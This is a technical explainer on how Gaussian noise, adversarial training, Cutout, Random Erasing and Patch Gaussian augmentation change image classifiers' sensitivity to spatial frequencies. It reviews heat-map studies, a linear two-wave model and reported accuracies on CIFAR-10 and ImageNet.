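Yin and colleagues tested whether classifiers behave this way. They trained a Wide ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with ten times the usual number of filters per layer, on CIFAR-10 with noise of up to 0.1, and probed it with waves of norm 4. Compared with the baseline model, the model trained with Gaussian noise was much more robust at higher frequencies and had what they call "a subtle but distinct lack of robustness" at the lowest ones. On the map, the low-error area in the centre shrank and error towards the edges fell.

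The ImageNet maps show a similar pattern, though they don't include the highest spatial frequencies. They are for a ResNet-50 trained with noise of up to 0.4 and tested with waves of norm 15.7.

Yin and colleagues also tested mixtures of waves, not just the single waves used for a heat map. For each colour channel of each CIFAR-10 test image, they drew random pixel noise, kept only a band of frequencies, and rescaled the result to norm 8, or about 0.25 per pixel. They varied the width of the band, starting from either the lowest or the highest frequencies. The noise-trained model did far better than the baseline on high-frequency noise. But when the noise was limited to a square three cells wide around frequency zero, which contains only waves of at most one cycle in each direction, the baseline had less than half the error of the noise-trained model.

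The comparison for low-frequency noise needs some care, because the models differ even on clean images. The baseline mislabelled 3.7 per cent of clean test images and the noise-trained model 6.3 per cent, so before anyone added noise the baseline already had only about 59 per cent as many errors. A ratio below one half does suggest extra low-frequency sensitivity, but the effect is smaller than the ratio alone implies. The evidence for the gain at high frequencies is much stronger, because there the noise-trained model wins despite its worse starting point. (Its lower accuracy on fog and low-contrast images is separate evidence of a weakness at low frequencies.)

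If the noise is stronger at some frequencies than at others, s² in the formula becomes s_k², and under the linear account sensitivity should fall most where the noise is strong relative to the image. Yin and colleagues trained a model with random noise whose spectrum matched that of the fog corruption, which is mostly low-frequency. As the formula predicts, this model was more robust to low-frequency waves, but it did worse on fog itself.

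### Adversarial training gives a similar map

Adversarial training replaces random noise with the most damaging change that a search can find for each training image, within a size limit. In the CIFAR-10 heat maps of Yin and colleagues, an adversarially trained model looks much like the noise-trained one, with a large gain at high frequencies and a loss at the lowest. In the band-limited test, the adversarially trained model also had more than twice the baseline's error in the narrow low band. This is weak evidence, because the model mislabelled 12.8 per cent of clean images, more than three times the baseline's rate.

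The linear model suggests why the maps are similar. The most harmful change of norm ε to a linear classifier's input is a scaled copy of the classifier's weights, with the sign that moves the score away from the correct class. This change shifts the score by ε times the norm of the weights, so adversarial training also penalises large weights regardless of frequency. Again, most of the penalty comes from the faint waves that need large weights.

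Adversarial training can have a larger effect than Gaussian noise, perhaps because random noise spreads over thousands of directions, nearly all of which are irrelevant to the score. Noise with standard deviation σ typically shifts a linear score by only σ times the norm of the weights, even though the total norm of the noise is far larger than σ. Krishnamachari and colleagues used noise with σ = 0.1 and adversarial changes of norm 1 on CIFAR-10, so in a linear model the adversarial changes would shift the score ten times as far. Their gradient-based curves show a much stronger shift towards low frequencies for adversarial training than for noise. The strength of the training perturbation may explain much of this difference.

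For a linear model, the most damaging input change of a given size is a scaled copy of the weights, so the spectrum of adversarial changes is another way to see which frequencies a model is sensitive to. Yin and colleagues computed this spectrum for their CIFAR-10 models. The changes were spread about evenly over all frequencies for the baseline model, but were concentrated at low frequencies for the adversarially trained model, much like the spectrum of photographs.

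### Sensitivity and the spectrum of the training images

The formula also covers models trained without noise, for which s² = 0 and the weight is a_k/v_k. In the example, the signal of each wave is proportional to the square root of its variance, so the weight is proportional to 1/√v_k and the faintest waves get the largest weights. Multiplying each wave by its weight gives all the waves equal variance, which is called whitening. Under the example's assumption about the signal, a baseline model is sensitive to fine detail because fine detail has so little variance in photographs.

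*A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) derives nearly the same behaviour for contrastive learning, which uses no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of one image and different outputs for different images. Torralba and Weiss prove that, for a small convolutional network with one layer of filters and image statistics that are the same at every position, the best filters are waves and the best network performs partial whitening. This network responds to only some frequencies, and its sensitivity to each of them is inversely related to the energy images have at that frequency.

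When the training alterations include noise as well as shifts, the model's optimal sensitivity moves to the middle frequencies, because whitening shifts it toward frequencies with little energy while robustness to noise shifts it toward frequencies with a lot. On the frequency plot, the area of highest sensitivity forms a ring around the centre, which is diamond-shaped for CIFAR-10.

The formula for the two-wave example has the same compromise built in. With a_k = √v_k the weight is

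$$w_k\propto\frac{\sqrt{v_k}}{v_k+s^2}$$

which is largest where v_k = s², that is, where the image and the noise are equally strong. A third wave with a variance of 0.09 would get a weight of about 1.67, more than either of the other two. Under the 1/f² rule it would have about 3.3 cycles. So we should not expect noise training to make a model most sensitive to the very lowest frequencies. It should lower the frequency at which sensitivity peaks, and more noise should lower it further.

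Torralba and Weiss tested their theory by training such networks on grey versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and on six sets of synthetic images with different spectra. With random crops as the alteration, the filters became waves on every data set. For networks that use the common nonlinearity (negative values set to zero), sensitivity multiplied by the square root of the image energy was roughly constant over the frequencies the network used. This is good evidence that a convolutional network's sensitivity can follow the spectrum of its training images. It is weaker evidence about ordinary classifiers, because the networks had a single convolutional layer, were trained without labels, and were far less accurate than the state of the art. With the stronger mix of alterations that practitioners use, the filters also became localised and no longer looked like simple waves.

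Krishnamachari and colleagues report that ordinary classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 images with severe noise became more sensitive to lower frequencies relative to higher ones. Training with only heavy blur, JPEG compression or pixelation had a similar effect. The noise result fits the formula directly, but the formula doesn't explain the blur result if s² is zero. Blur shrinks the signal and the natural variation of a high-frequency wave together, so a linear model could compensate with a larger weight. In practice s² is never quite zero, because weight decay has the same effect as a little noise. Once blur makes a wave fainter than that small amount of noise, the wave's weight falls. This agrees with Godfrey and colleagues' argument about weight penalties.

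### Where the linear model falls short

A linear model on raw pixels classifies photographs poorly. Geras and Sutton trained one on CIFAR-10 and got an error of about 60 per cent, against less than 4 per cent for the Wide ResNet. One reason is that real images don't fit the example's assumption that each wave has a typical value for cats. Moving the cat half a wavelength to the side turns the wave's crests into troughs, so over many positions the label signal a_k of a single wave averages out to almost nothing. A cat is recognizable from the way many waves line up to form edges and textures, and the formula has no term for combinations of waves.

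The formula also gives each frequency one fixed weight for all images. A deep network can respond to fine detail in one image and suppress it in another, for instance by keeping a long, continuous edge and discarding isolated specks. Gaussian augmentation favors this because some training images are nearly clean. A network that adapted this way could have low error under added high-frequency noise and still use fine detail in clean images.

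Removing the high wave in the two-wave example lowers the accuracy of the model trained without noise by 8 percentage points, and that of the noise-trained model by only about 2. Krishnamachari and colleagues did the equivalent with ResNet-50 models on a 25-class subset of ImageNet, removing everything above 20 cycles from the test images. The baseline's accuracy fell from 84.6 to 54.2 per cent, but the noise-trained model's fell further, from 84.8 to 36.7 per cent. On CIFAR-10, with everything above 7 cycles removed, the noise-trained model did better than the baseline, but only by 7.5 percentage points (32.4 against 24.9 per cent).

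## What covering part of an image teaches a model

Covering a square of an image removes broad gradients and fine detail in roughly the proportions in which the image contains them. Unlike Gaussian noise, it therefore has no clear tendency to make a model rely more on low frequencies than on high ones. Most explanations of why Cutout works start from the change in which parts of the image are available to the model.

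### The spectrum of a covered square

Cutout's fill colour counts as zero, so covering a square subtracts the part of the image inside it. This missing part is the disturbance, and it equals the image multiplied by a window that is 1 inside the square and 0 outside. Multiplying two images pixel by pixel convolves their frequency spectra, so the window spreads each wave of the image over neighbouring frequencies.

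Along a row of N pixels, a window W pixels wide moves a wave's strength by k cycles in proportion to

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi Wk/N)}{\sin(\pi k/N)}\right|$$

*From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) derives this expression for masked autoencoders, networks that learn to fill in the covered parts of an image. The expression is largest at k = 0 and first reaches zero at k = N/W. On CIFAR-10, where N = 32, the first zero is at k = 2 for a 16-pixel square and k = 4 for an 8-pixel one. Cutting a wave of 5 cycles down to 16 pixels of its row spreads it over other frequencies, with about 91 per cent of the remaining energy at 4, 5 and 6 cycles.

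If the images have the same statistics at every position, the average energy of the disturbance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat d(u,v)|^2=\frac{W^2}{N^2}\,\bar P(u,v)$$

where P̄(u,v) is the energy of the images averaged over frequencies near (u,v). A 16-pixel square inside a CIFAR-10 image thus removes about a quarter of the energy at each frequency, with some smearing.

The square's sharp edges add some high-frequency energy, mainly to waves that run straight across or straight down, because the edges are horizontal and vertical. For W = 16 and an exact 1/f² spectrum, the formula gives about twice the proportional amount at 16 cycles across, and hardly more than the proportional amount at the diagonal corners of the map. The edges are stronger when the square covers a very bright or very dark area.

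But even an image full of sharp edges has a spectrum that falls with frequency. "Dead leaves" images are an extreme case, consisting only of shapes covering one another. *Mixtures of Conditional Gaussian Scale Mixtures Applied to Multiscale Image Representations* reports that their second-order statistics, which include the spectrum, are very similar to those of natural images. Koch, Denzler and Redies (2010), in *1/f2 Characteristics and Isotropy in the Fourier Power Spectra of Visual Art*, found a similar fall in cartoons and comics.

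The argument depends on the covered pixels forming a block. A single covered pixel is a window with W = 1, which spreads each wave over all 32 frequencies. Many such pixels at random positions act much like white noise. *Structured-Noise Masked Modeling for Video, Audio and Beyond* (2025) makes the same distinction for video and audio masks, where low-frequency masks are large connected blocks and high-frequency masks are fine speckle.

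### The two-wave example with a covered square

In the linear example of cats and trucks, pixel noise added the same variance s² to both waves and cut the weights from 1 and 10 to 0.92 and 1.0. Occlusion instead adds variance in proportion to what is already there. If the added variance is c·v_k, the best weights become

$$w_k\propto\frac{a_k}{v_k+c\,v_k}=\frac{1}{1+c}\cdot\frac{a_k}{v_k}$$

With c = 0.25 they are 0.8 and 8. Both have shrunk by a fifth, the low wave still accounts for half of the decision, and sensitivity relative to a typical cat's score is still 0.5 and 5. (Covering part of the image also weakens the label signal, but by the same share at both frequencies.)

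Bisulco and colleagues prove a related result for linear autoencoders. Gaussian noise adds a plain penalty on squared weights, while masking a share m of the patches adds a penalty of strength m(1−m) that scales the weights by the data's covariance within each patch. If we simplify this to independent waves, the penalty on each wave is proportional to v_k w_k², where v_k is the wave's variance and w_k is its weight. Under pixel noise, the penalty on the high wave was 100 times that on the low one. Under masking, it is 1 × 1² = 1 for the low wave and 0.01 × 10² = 1 for the high wave, so the penalty does not favor giving up fine detail first.

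The linear account therefore predicts no change in relative sensitivity to low and high frequencies, except perhaps a small shift towards low frequencies, because the square's edges could make high frequencies slightly less reliable. The increased use of high frequencies that Lopes and colleagues report for Cutout needs another explanation.

Bisulco and colleagues found that linear masked autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10 used more distant pixels than plain or denoising autoencoders did, and that larger patches and heavier masking increased the distance. This happens because the pixels nearest to a missing one are usually missing too. A classifier does not have to reconstruct anything, so the result may not apply to Cutout.

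### A block of noise compared with scattered noise

Zhong and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of a connected block. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with Random Erasing, then compared it with the same network trained on images in which randomly scattered pixels were replaced with random values. In both cases they altered half of the training images. The table gives the error on clean test images, averaged over five runs.

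| Training images | Test error |
|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 5.17% |
| Random Erasing | 4.31% |
| Scattered noise, 1% of pixels | 5.38% |
| Scattered noise, 10% of pixels | 6.13% |
| Scattered noise, 20% of pixels | 6.25% |
| Scattered noise, 40% of pixels | 6.52% |

Zhong and colleagues compare erasing with the 40 per cent row for scattered noise because they say the two alter about the same number of pixels. But the erased rectangle covers between 2 and 40 per cent of the image, so it covers about a fifth on average, or somewhat less because the procedure redraws rectangles that do not fit. The 10 and 20 per cent rows are fairer comparisons. The conclusion still holds, since every level of scattered noise did worse than the baseline. Scattered noise also differs from Gaussian augmentation, which shifts every pixel a little and leaves none wholly uninformative.

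The spectrum of the fill cannot explain the difference. Filling a fifth of the image with random values adds as much white noise as applying Gaussian noise with σ of about 0.13 to the whole image, whether the altered pixels are together or apart. A linear model would give less weight to fine detail in both cases. But the mean-colour fill, which adds no such noise, did about as well as the random fill, with an error of 4.35 per cent.

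Scattered pixels leave much less of the image intact at the scale of a small filter than a compact rectangle of the same area does. When 20 per cent of the pixels are altered at scattered positions, only about 13 per cent of 3×3 windows contain no altered pixel (0.8 to the ninth power). With the rectangle, about 70 per cent of windows are unaltered. Fine detail therefore remains usable over most of the partly covered image, and a nonlinear network can learn to ignore the rest. DeVries and Taylor argue that when single pixels or activations are dropped, their neighbours still carry most of the lost information, so the network becomes more robust to noise but never has to do without a whole feature.

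Random Erasing also helps on covered test images. When a randomly filled rectangle covered half of each image, error was 56.36 per cent for the model trained with erasing and 75.04 per cent for the baseline. These rectangles were larger than any in training but had the same kind of fill, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with that fill. A parked car in front of another car is a harder test, because the car in front has features of its own.

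### Making other evidence pay

DeVries and Taylor wanted a network to use the full context of an image instead of a few visual features that may be missing. *MaskAnyNet* (2025) repeats this as the standard account of Cutout and Random Erasing, saying that both methods keep a network from relying too much on certain local features.

Covering part of an image could make a classifier learn more from the rest because of how the loss function works. For two classes, a common choice is log(1+e^(−z)), where z is the score in favour of the correct class. The size of its slope, 1/(1+e^z), determines how strongly an image changes the weights. Suppose a cat's face alone gives z = 5. The slope is then about 0.007, and the network learns almost nothing from the tail in the same picture. If a square covers the face and z drops to 0, the slope is 0.5, so the tail has about 75 times as much influence on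 training.

In *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove that partly removing features during training can make a three-layer convolutional network learn more of them. In their data model, every class has two features, such as the nose and tail of an aircraft, and either is enough to identify it. Most images contain both features strongly, but a few contain only one strongly. Without augmentation, the network learns just one feature per class, and its random starting weights largely determine which. It then classifies the images with two strong features correctly, but only about half of those with one. If augmentation sometimes removes most of one feature, the network learns both and classifies nearly all images of either kind correctly.

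The theorem assumes that the augmentation weakens one feature and spares the other, which a random square does only by chance. It also requires a large number of classes. The experiments agree with the theorem but do not test it closely. On CIFAR-100, Cutout raised the accuracy of a VGG-16 network from 63.69 to 66.86 per cent and that of a DenseNet-121 from 73.75 to 77.60 per cent. Random cropping, which Li and colleagues also count as feature removal, raised the same baselines to 69.27 and 77.83 per cent. But cropping also changes the object's position, and accuracy does not measure how many features a network has learned.

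Activations inside the network provide some more direct evidence. DeVries and Taylor compared the average strength of activations in two ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, one with Cutout and one without. With Cutout, the early layers responded more strongly overall, and the deeper layers had more units with strong responses. They interpreted this as the model using a wider variety of features. The results fit that interpretation, but a larger activation doesn't necessarily have more influence on the model's answer, because later weights can shrink it.

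Recent work on masked autoencoders suggests that both the amount hidden and the variety of hidden parts matter. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) trained convolutional autoencoders on CIFAR-10 and tested how well a simple classifier could use the features they had learned. Drawing a new mask each time an image came up gave better features than keeping one mask per image. Random crops and flips nearly closed the gap at low masking ratios but not at high ones. They helped because they also change the content the network has to predict. Cutout draws a new square each time, so a network can rarely learn to rely on what one square leaves visible.

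### Rare features and distracting patches

Cutout can also produce a similar benefit by covering a distraction. Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, show this in a model where each image has only one informative part, so there is no second cue to fall back on.

Each image is a set of patches with one of two labels. One patch contains a feature of the correct class, such as a cat's face. Another contains strong random noise, called the dominant noise, and a weak trace of a feature unrelated to the label. The remaining patches contain weaker background noise. Features are common, rare or extremely rare. The network has two layers and one trainable filter per class. Cutout sets a fixed number of randomly chosen patches to zero, always fewer than half. CutMix, the third method in the comparison, pastes patches from one image into another and mixes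 the two labels in proportion to area.

A network can fit a training image either by learning its feature or by memorising its noise. Early in training, it learns common features first, then dominant noise, rare features, background noise and finally extremely rare features. Without augmentation, the network learns the common features and then memorises the dominant noise in the images that lack them. Once it classifies those images confidently, the slope of the loss is close to zero, so it never learns their features. New images with those features have different noise, so the network can only guess how to classify them.

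Cutout produces some copies of an image in which the dominant noise is covered but the feature remains. With 8 patches and 2 of them covered, this happens in about 21 per cent of copies. The network then learns rare features, because it learns them faster than the background noise. It still misses extremely rare features, because it learns even the background noise faster, and that noise occupies too many patches to cover at once. A network trained with CutMix can reach a solution in which every patch of every training image contributes equally to the output, so it learns all the features, along with the noise.

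Oh and Yun prove these results for patches with enough dimensions. They also ran a simulation with 300 images of three patches each, in which the common, rare and extremely rare features had shares of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. In the theorems' results below, ρ_R and ρ_E are the total shares of rare and extremely rare features.

| Training | Features learned | Test accuracy | With the simulation's shares |
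|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | Common | 1 − ½(ρ_R + ρ_E) | 90% |
| Cutout | Common and rare | 1 − ½ρ_E | 97.5% |
| CutMix | All | Close to 1 | Close to 100% |

The last column comes only from applying the formulas. The simulation measured how strongly the filters responded to each feature, and these responses followed the pattern in the table, although the simulation's settings did not quite satisfy the theorems' assumptions.

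Oh and Yun call the rare features "low-frequency" because few images contain them, not because their spatial frequency is low. Their examples of rare CIFAR-10 features include frogs with unusual colours. The two senses happen to coincide for an unusual overall colour, which is rare and has a very low spatial frequency, and for ordinary cat fur, which is common and has a high one. But the patches in the theory are abstract lists of numbers with no spatial frequency, so the theorem that Cutout helps with "low-frequency features" neither supports nor contradicts any heat map.

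The evidence from real images is modest. Oh and Yun trained ResNet-18 models on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, then used a published score of how regular each image is to examine the models' mistakes on the rest. Misclassified images had an average score of 0.687 without augmentation, 0.679 with Cutout and 0.670 with CutMix. Lower scores mean the remaining mistakes are on more unusual images, as the theory predicts. But the differences are small, and any method that improves accuracy by fixing the easier mistakes first would produce the same trend.

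### Occlusion on ImageNet

Cutout does not help on ImageNet in ordinary training, so covering parts of objects does not always teach a network useful new features. Fong and Vedaldi (2019), in *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification*, made it help by putting two copies of each image in the same training batch, one covered and one whole.

Fong and Vedaldi trained a ResNet-50 on whole images paired with covered copies. Hide-and-Seek, which gives each cell of a 4×4 grid an even chance of being covered, raised accuracy from 76.40 to 77.02 per cent over three runs. The best Cutout setting, six squares of 84 pixels, reached 77.25 per cent, but that is a single run picked from several settings. Using two whole copies gave 76.40 per cent, so duplication alone did not cause the gains. When covered and whole images were mixed without pairing, the network generally did worse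 than the baseline, even with half of the images left whole.

The gains depend on the network and the comparison. AlexNet and two VGG networks improved by less than 0.1 percentage points over their paired baselines. Cutout added about 0.1 points over a ResNet-50 trained on four independently cropped copies of each image (77.82 against 77.71 per cent). The network did nearly as well, at 77.75 per cent, when every copy was covered. DeVries and Taylor found that Cutout needed some largely visible images on CIFAR-10, but this is not true in every case.

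It is also unclear whether covering the most informative part of an image works best. An early version of Cutout covered the regions with the strongest activations, often heads, legs or wheels, but DeVries and Taylor found that random squares worked just as well. Fong and Vedaldi report that, for a VGG-16 network with batch normalisation, covering the most important 6 per cent of an image was comparable to covering 50 per cent at random. The accuracies were 75.06 and 75.02 per cent, against a baseline of 74.95. Differences this small are within the variation between runs, so the two methods may look equivalent because neither had much effect.

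### Which spatial frequencies could gain

The theories of Li and colleagues and of Oh and Yun predict that a network will learn additional features, but not whether these will be coarse or fine. That depends on which features the network used before and which remain when a square of the image is covered.

Occlusion could plausibly make a network use high frequencies more. Fur covers most of a cat, so a square hides only some of it, but the same square can break an outline that spans the whole image. A network trained to classify the image correctly wherever the square falls may come to rely more on texture. The two-wave calculation does not capture this possibility, because a weighted sum of waves cannot represent whether there is fur somewhere in the picture.

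Covering part of an image could also make a model rely more on coarse features. If the baseline model relies on a small, detailed part such as a face, covering it should push the model towards the body and the surroundings, some of which are coarse. Fong and Vedaldi found that their occlusion-trained ResNet-50 tended to respond to more of an object's surface, though their pictures show cases in which that model was right and the baseline was wrong. The best size for the covering square may also point to this effect. It is smaller for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which DeVries and Taylor suggest is because telling a hundred classes apart depends more on small details and less on context.

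## The direct comparison of Cutout, Gaussian noise and noise patches

Lopes and colleagues found that a network trained with strong Gaussian noise blocked high spatial frequencies in its first layer and made few errors on images with an added high-frequency wave. A network trained with Cutout let high frequencies through its first layer, and its errors on such images stayed high. A network trained with Patch Gaussian, which adds noise only inside a random square, also let high frequencies through its first layer but made fairly few errors on these images.

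### Noise inside a random square

The code that Lopes and colleagues published for Patch Gaussian does the following to each training image:

1. Make a noisy copy of the whole image, exactly as Gaussian augmentation does.
2. Place a square W pixels wide at random, as Cutout does.
3. Replace the original pixels inside the square with those of the noisy copy.

In symbols, with ε for the noise and m equal to 1 inside the square and 0 outside,

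$$\tilde{x}=m\cdot\mathrm{clip}(x+\varepsilon)+(1-m)\cdot x$$

The code can also draw W at random, from 1 up to a maximum, and Lopes and colleagues used this option for the ResNet-50.

Widening the square makes the method more like Gaussian augmentation. The two are the same only if the square always covers the whole image. Since the square's centre can land in a corner, its width W must be about twice the image's width. A 32-pixel square covers only 56 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image on average.

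Raising the noise level makes the method more like Cutout, because strong noise hides whatever was in the square. The two never become identical, since Cutout fills the square with one flat colour. Very strong noise, once clipped, instead leaves each colour channel of each pixel either fully dark or fully bright at random, which is closer to Random Erasing. σ can also be anything down to zero, so even with a maximum of 1.0, about one image in ten gets a patch with σ below 0.1, which is light grain.

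### Clean accuracy

Lopes and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 (Wide ResNet-28-10 and the larger Shake-Shake-112) and two on ImageNet (ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-200), all with the usual flips and crops. For each augmentation, they tried several strengths and kept the model most robust to Gaussian noise among those whose clean accuracy reached a set minimum. If none reached it, they generally kept the most accurate model. The table gives the selected models' clean accuracy.

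| | Wide ResNet-28-10 | Shake-Shake-112 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96.2% | 96.8% | 76.4% | 78.6% |
| Cutout | 96.8% | 97.1% | 76.2% | 78.6% |
| Gaussian | 94.1% | 94.6% | 75.6% | 78.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 96.6% | 97.2% | 76.0% | 78.7% |

On CIFAR-10, Cutout improved the accuracy of both networks, while Gaussian augmentation lowered it by about two percentage points. On ImageNet, Cutout helped neither network. Patch Gaussian beat the baseline on three of the four networks, though by only 0.1 points on the ResNet-200, and fell 0.4 points below it on the ResNet-50. Lopes and colleagues therefore claim better accuracy only for networks that are large relative to the data set. The selection rule may account for some of the ResNet-50's loss. The minimum accuracy it allowed was 76.0 per cent, exactly what Patch Gaussian reached, so a less noise-robust setting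 might have been more accurate.

The tables give one result per model and don't show how much results vary between training runs. Patch Gaussian's gain on the Wide ResNet is 40 of the 10,000 test images, and a different random start could plausibly change a result by that much. The loss from Gaussian augmentation is 210 images, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?*, averaged ten runs per model and found a larger benefit from Cutout. It raised the accuracy of a Wide ResNet-28-10 from 95.5 to 96.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 78.8 to 81.2 per cent on CIFAR-100. A narrower Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.2 reached 93.2 per cent, against 93.8 with flips and crops. It therefore seems reliable that Cutout raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Gaussian noise lowers it, although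 Cubuk is an author of both papers, so this is not a fully independent check. The two papers' baselines differ by 0.7 points even though the network, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs are the same, so accuracies from different papers shouldn't be compared at this level of detail.

### Three measurements of high-frequency sensitivity

To see what the augmentations had changed, Lopes and colleagues made two Fourier heat maps for each model, using the same wave sizes as Yin and colleagues. One shows the change in the network's activations right after the first convolution, and the other shows the test error. They also measured accuracy on high-pass-filtered images. The filter removes all frequencies within a chosen radius of zero, so a larger radius leaves only finer detail.

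| | First layer's response to high frequencies | Error with an added high-frequency wave | Accuracy on high-pass images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | Strong | High | Similar to the baseline |
| Gaussian | Weak | Low | Below the baseline |
| Patch Gaussian | Strong | Fairly low | Similar to the baseline |

The first-layer map is simpler than it looks. Convolution is linear, so for a filter w, an image X and an added wave of norm v,

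$$w*(X+r\,v\,U)-w*X=r\,v\,(w*U)$$

and the image drops out. The map would be the same for photographs of cats, photographs of trucks or blank paper. It shows only how strongly the first layer's filters, taken together, respond to each frequency. (Lopes and colleagues describe the quantity as the change in the norm of the activations, which could also mean the difference between two norms. They say they follow Yin and colleagues, who take the norm of the difference, as above.)

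The pictures of the filters show the same weights in another form, so they don't add independent evidence. Lopes and colleagues show all the filters for the ResNet-50. The models trained with Cutout and Patch Gaussian have filters with fine stripes. The model trained with Gaussian noise lacks these, and some of its filters look like random speckle instead. Lopes and colleagues suggest that training never shaped the speckled filters and that they matter little, because the model is so insensitive to high frequencies.

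This is plausible, because a network's weights start out as random numbers, and nothing in training would push a filter that never helps to reduce the error towards a pattern. Speckled filters also respond to all frequencies about equally, so if their weights were large, the first-layer map would show a clear response at high frequencies, and it doesn't. But a filter with small weights could still matter, because the normalisation layer that follows it in a ResNet can scale its weak output back up. Setting the speckled filters to zero and measuring accuracy again would show whether they matter. Lopes and colleagues left the importance of individual filters to future work.

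The high-pass test clearly supports one half of the account by Lopes and colleagues, because the model trained with Gaussian noise could not use fine detail when only fine detail was available, while the others could. The Cutout model did about as well as the baseline on high-pass images. This doesn't clearly support their conclusion that Cutout encourages the use of high-frequency information, and that this could explain its better accuracy on CIFAR-10. If Cutout had improved the network's use of fine detail, one would expect the Cutout model to do better than the baseline on this test. The result is consistent with Cutout leaving the use of high frequencies unchanged, which the linear account of occlusion also predicts.

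Their object detection experiment gives some further support to the claim about Gaussian noise. They trained the detector RetinaNet on COCO, a set of photographs with the objects marked, and scored it by mean average precision, where higher is better. On clean images the baseline scored 33.2, Gaussian augmentation 29.3 and Patch Gaussian 34.2. Gaussian augmentation lowered the score by 16 per cent on small objects, 12 per cent on medium ones and 9 per cent on large ones. Small objects take up few pixels and have only fine detail to identify them, so one would expect this order if the noise had made the network discard fine detail. In absolute points, though, the score fell least on small objects (2.5, against 4.3 for the other two sizes), because their baseline score was low.

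### From the first layer to the final answer

Patch Gaussian is the most informative of the three cases because high frequencies pass through its first layer about as freely as in the Cutout model, but disturbing them changes fewer answers. The heat map of test error alone would have made Patch Gaussian look like a weaker version of Gaussian augmentation. Adding the first-layer heat map shows that a network may be stable under high-frequency noise for two reasons. Its first layer may discard the fine detail, in which case no later layer can recover it, or later layers may receive the detail and tolerate the noise.

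Later layers might do this by comparing regions. Suppose a first-layer filter responds to fine stripes, and its average response is 5 on a cat's fur and 1 on the wall behind it. A later layer that subtracts the wall's response from the fur's gets 4. If adding a fine wave to the whole image raises the response by 3 everywhere, to 8 and 4, the difference is still 4. The first-layer map would show a large change, but the network's answer would stay the same. These numbers are invented, and a real network's responses would not add up so neatly, but the example shows that the two maps can differ without contradicting each other.

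Lopes and colleagues measured only the first convolution and the final error, so it isn't known where in the network the disturbance fades. Maps at several depths, like those of Yin and colleagues, would show where.

The linear account of noise cannot explain why Patch Gaussian and Gaussian augmentation differ so much in the first layer. The patch that Lopes and colleagues selected for the Wide ResNet is 25 pixels wide, with noise of up to 1.0, and covers about 40 per cent of an image on average. Before clipping, it therefore adds about 40 per cent as much noise energy at every frequency as full-image noise of the same strength. In the example of the cats and trucks, the low wave's share of the decision is 50 per cent without noise, 90 per cent when s² is 0.09, and still 82 per cent when s² is reduced to 40 per cent of that value. A linear model would therefore lose most of its sensitivity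 to fine detail with either augmentation.

A linear model cannot treat the noisy part of an image differently from the clean part. Under Patch Gaussian, most images contain one region where fine detail is intact and another where it is useless, and the network gets a lower training error if it can use fine detail in the first and ignore it in the second. With strong noise over the whole image, there is usually no clean region, so keeping the fine-striped filters brings little benefit. This explanation fits the results and resembles the one for why a covered rectangle helps where scattered noise hurts, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

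### How strong the augmentations were

The main heat maps and the accuracy table show different models. For the maps, Lopes and colleagues hand-picked much stronger settings for Cutout and Gaussian augmentation to make the effects easier to see.

| | Accuracy table | Main heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout width, CIFAR-10 | 12 pixels | 22 pixels |
| Average share of image covered | 12% | 32% |
| Cutout width, ImageNet | 60 pixels | 200 pixels |
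| Average share of image covered | 6% | 48% |
| Gaussian, maximum σ, both data sets | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Patch Gaussian, CIFAR-10 | 25 pixels, σ up to 1.0 | The same |
| Patch Gaussian, ImageNet | Up to 250 pixels, σ up to 1.0 | The same |

*The rows for CIFAR-10 refer to the Wide ResNet and those for ImageNet to the ResNet-50. The shares covered follow from the widths, allowing for squares that extend past the edge.*

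A maximum σ of 1.0 is extreme for pixels that lie between 0 and 1. At that level, about 62 per cent of mid-grey values become fully dark or fully bright. Under the 1/f² rule, raising σ tenfold also reduces the frequency at which noise and image are equally strong to a tenth of its previous value. A network trained this way would be unlikely to keep its fine-striped filters.

This matters because Lopes and colleagues use the maps to explain the accuracies. They suggest that the Gaussian model scores lower on clean images because its first layer discards useful high-frequency information. The model that scored 94.1 per cent was trained with a tenth of the noise, so its first layer may have discarded much less. Krishnamachari and colleagues found their slight shift with a constant σ of 0.1, which is more noise than a σ drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1.

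The advantage of the stronger settings is that they make the three methods more comparable. The Gaussian model in the maps has the same maximum noise as Patch Gaussian, and the Cutout square on CIFAR-10 is nearly as wide as the noise patch. The maps therefore show reasonably well what happens when noise of a given strength fills a patch or the whole image, but they are a poor guide to what happens at the strengths people would normally use.

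Lopes and colleagues put the heat maps of the milder models in an appendix and state that predictions become less sensitive to high frequencies at every augmentation strength they tried. Yin and colleagues' map of a Wide ResNet trained with noise of up to 0.1 agrees with this for Gaussian augmentation. Both findings concern the final predictions, while the claim that the first layer acts as a low-pass filter depends more on the models trained with strong augmentation.

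The comparison is also visual, since Lopes and colleagues describe the maps in words and do not report averages over a low and a high frequency band. Ueno and colleagues later reported such averages for pruned networks. Their absence matters little for the difference between the Gaussian and Cutout maps, which is large. It matters more for finer comparisons, such as whether Cutout's first layer passes more high-frequency information than the baseline's, because the units of a layer's map are arbitrary.

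### A second heat map for Cutout

In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) made heat maps showing how waves of different frequencies, added to CIFAR-10 test images, affected the error of three Wide ResNets. The baseline, trained with flips and crops, was robust to low-frequency waves, but its error exceeded 80 per cent at high frequencies. The Cutout model was similarly fragile. The third model was trained with AugMix, which applies several chains of simple operations, such as rotation, to an image and blends the results. It had far lower error at middle and high frequencies.

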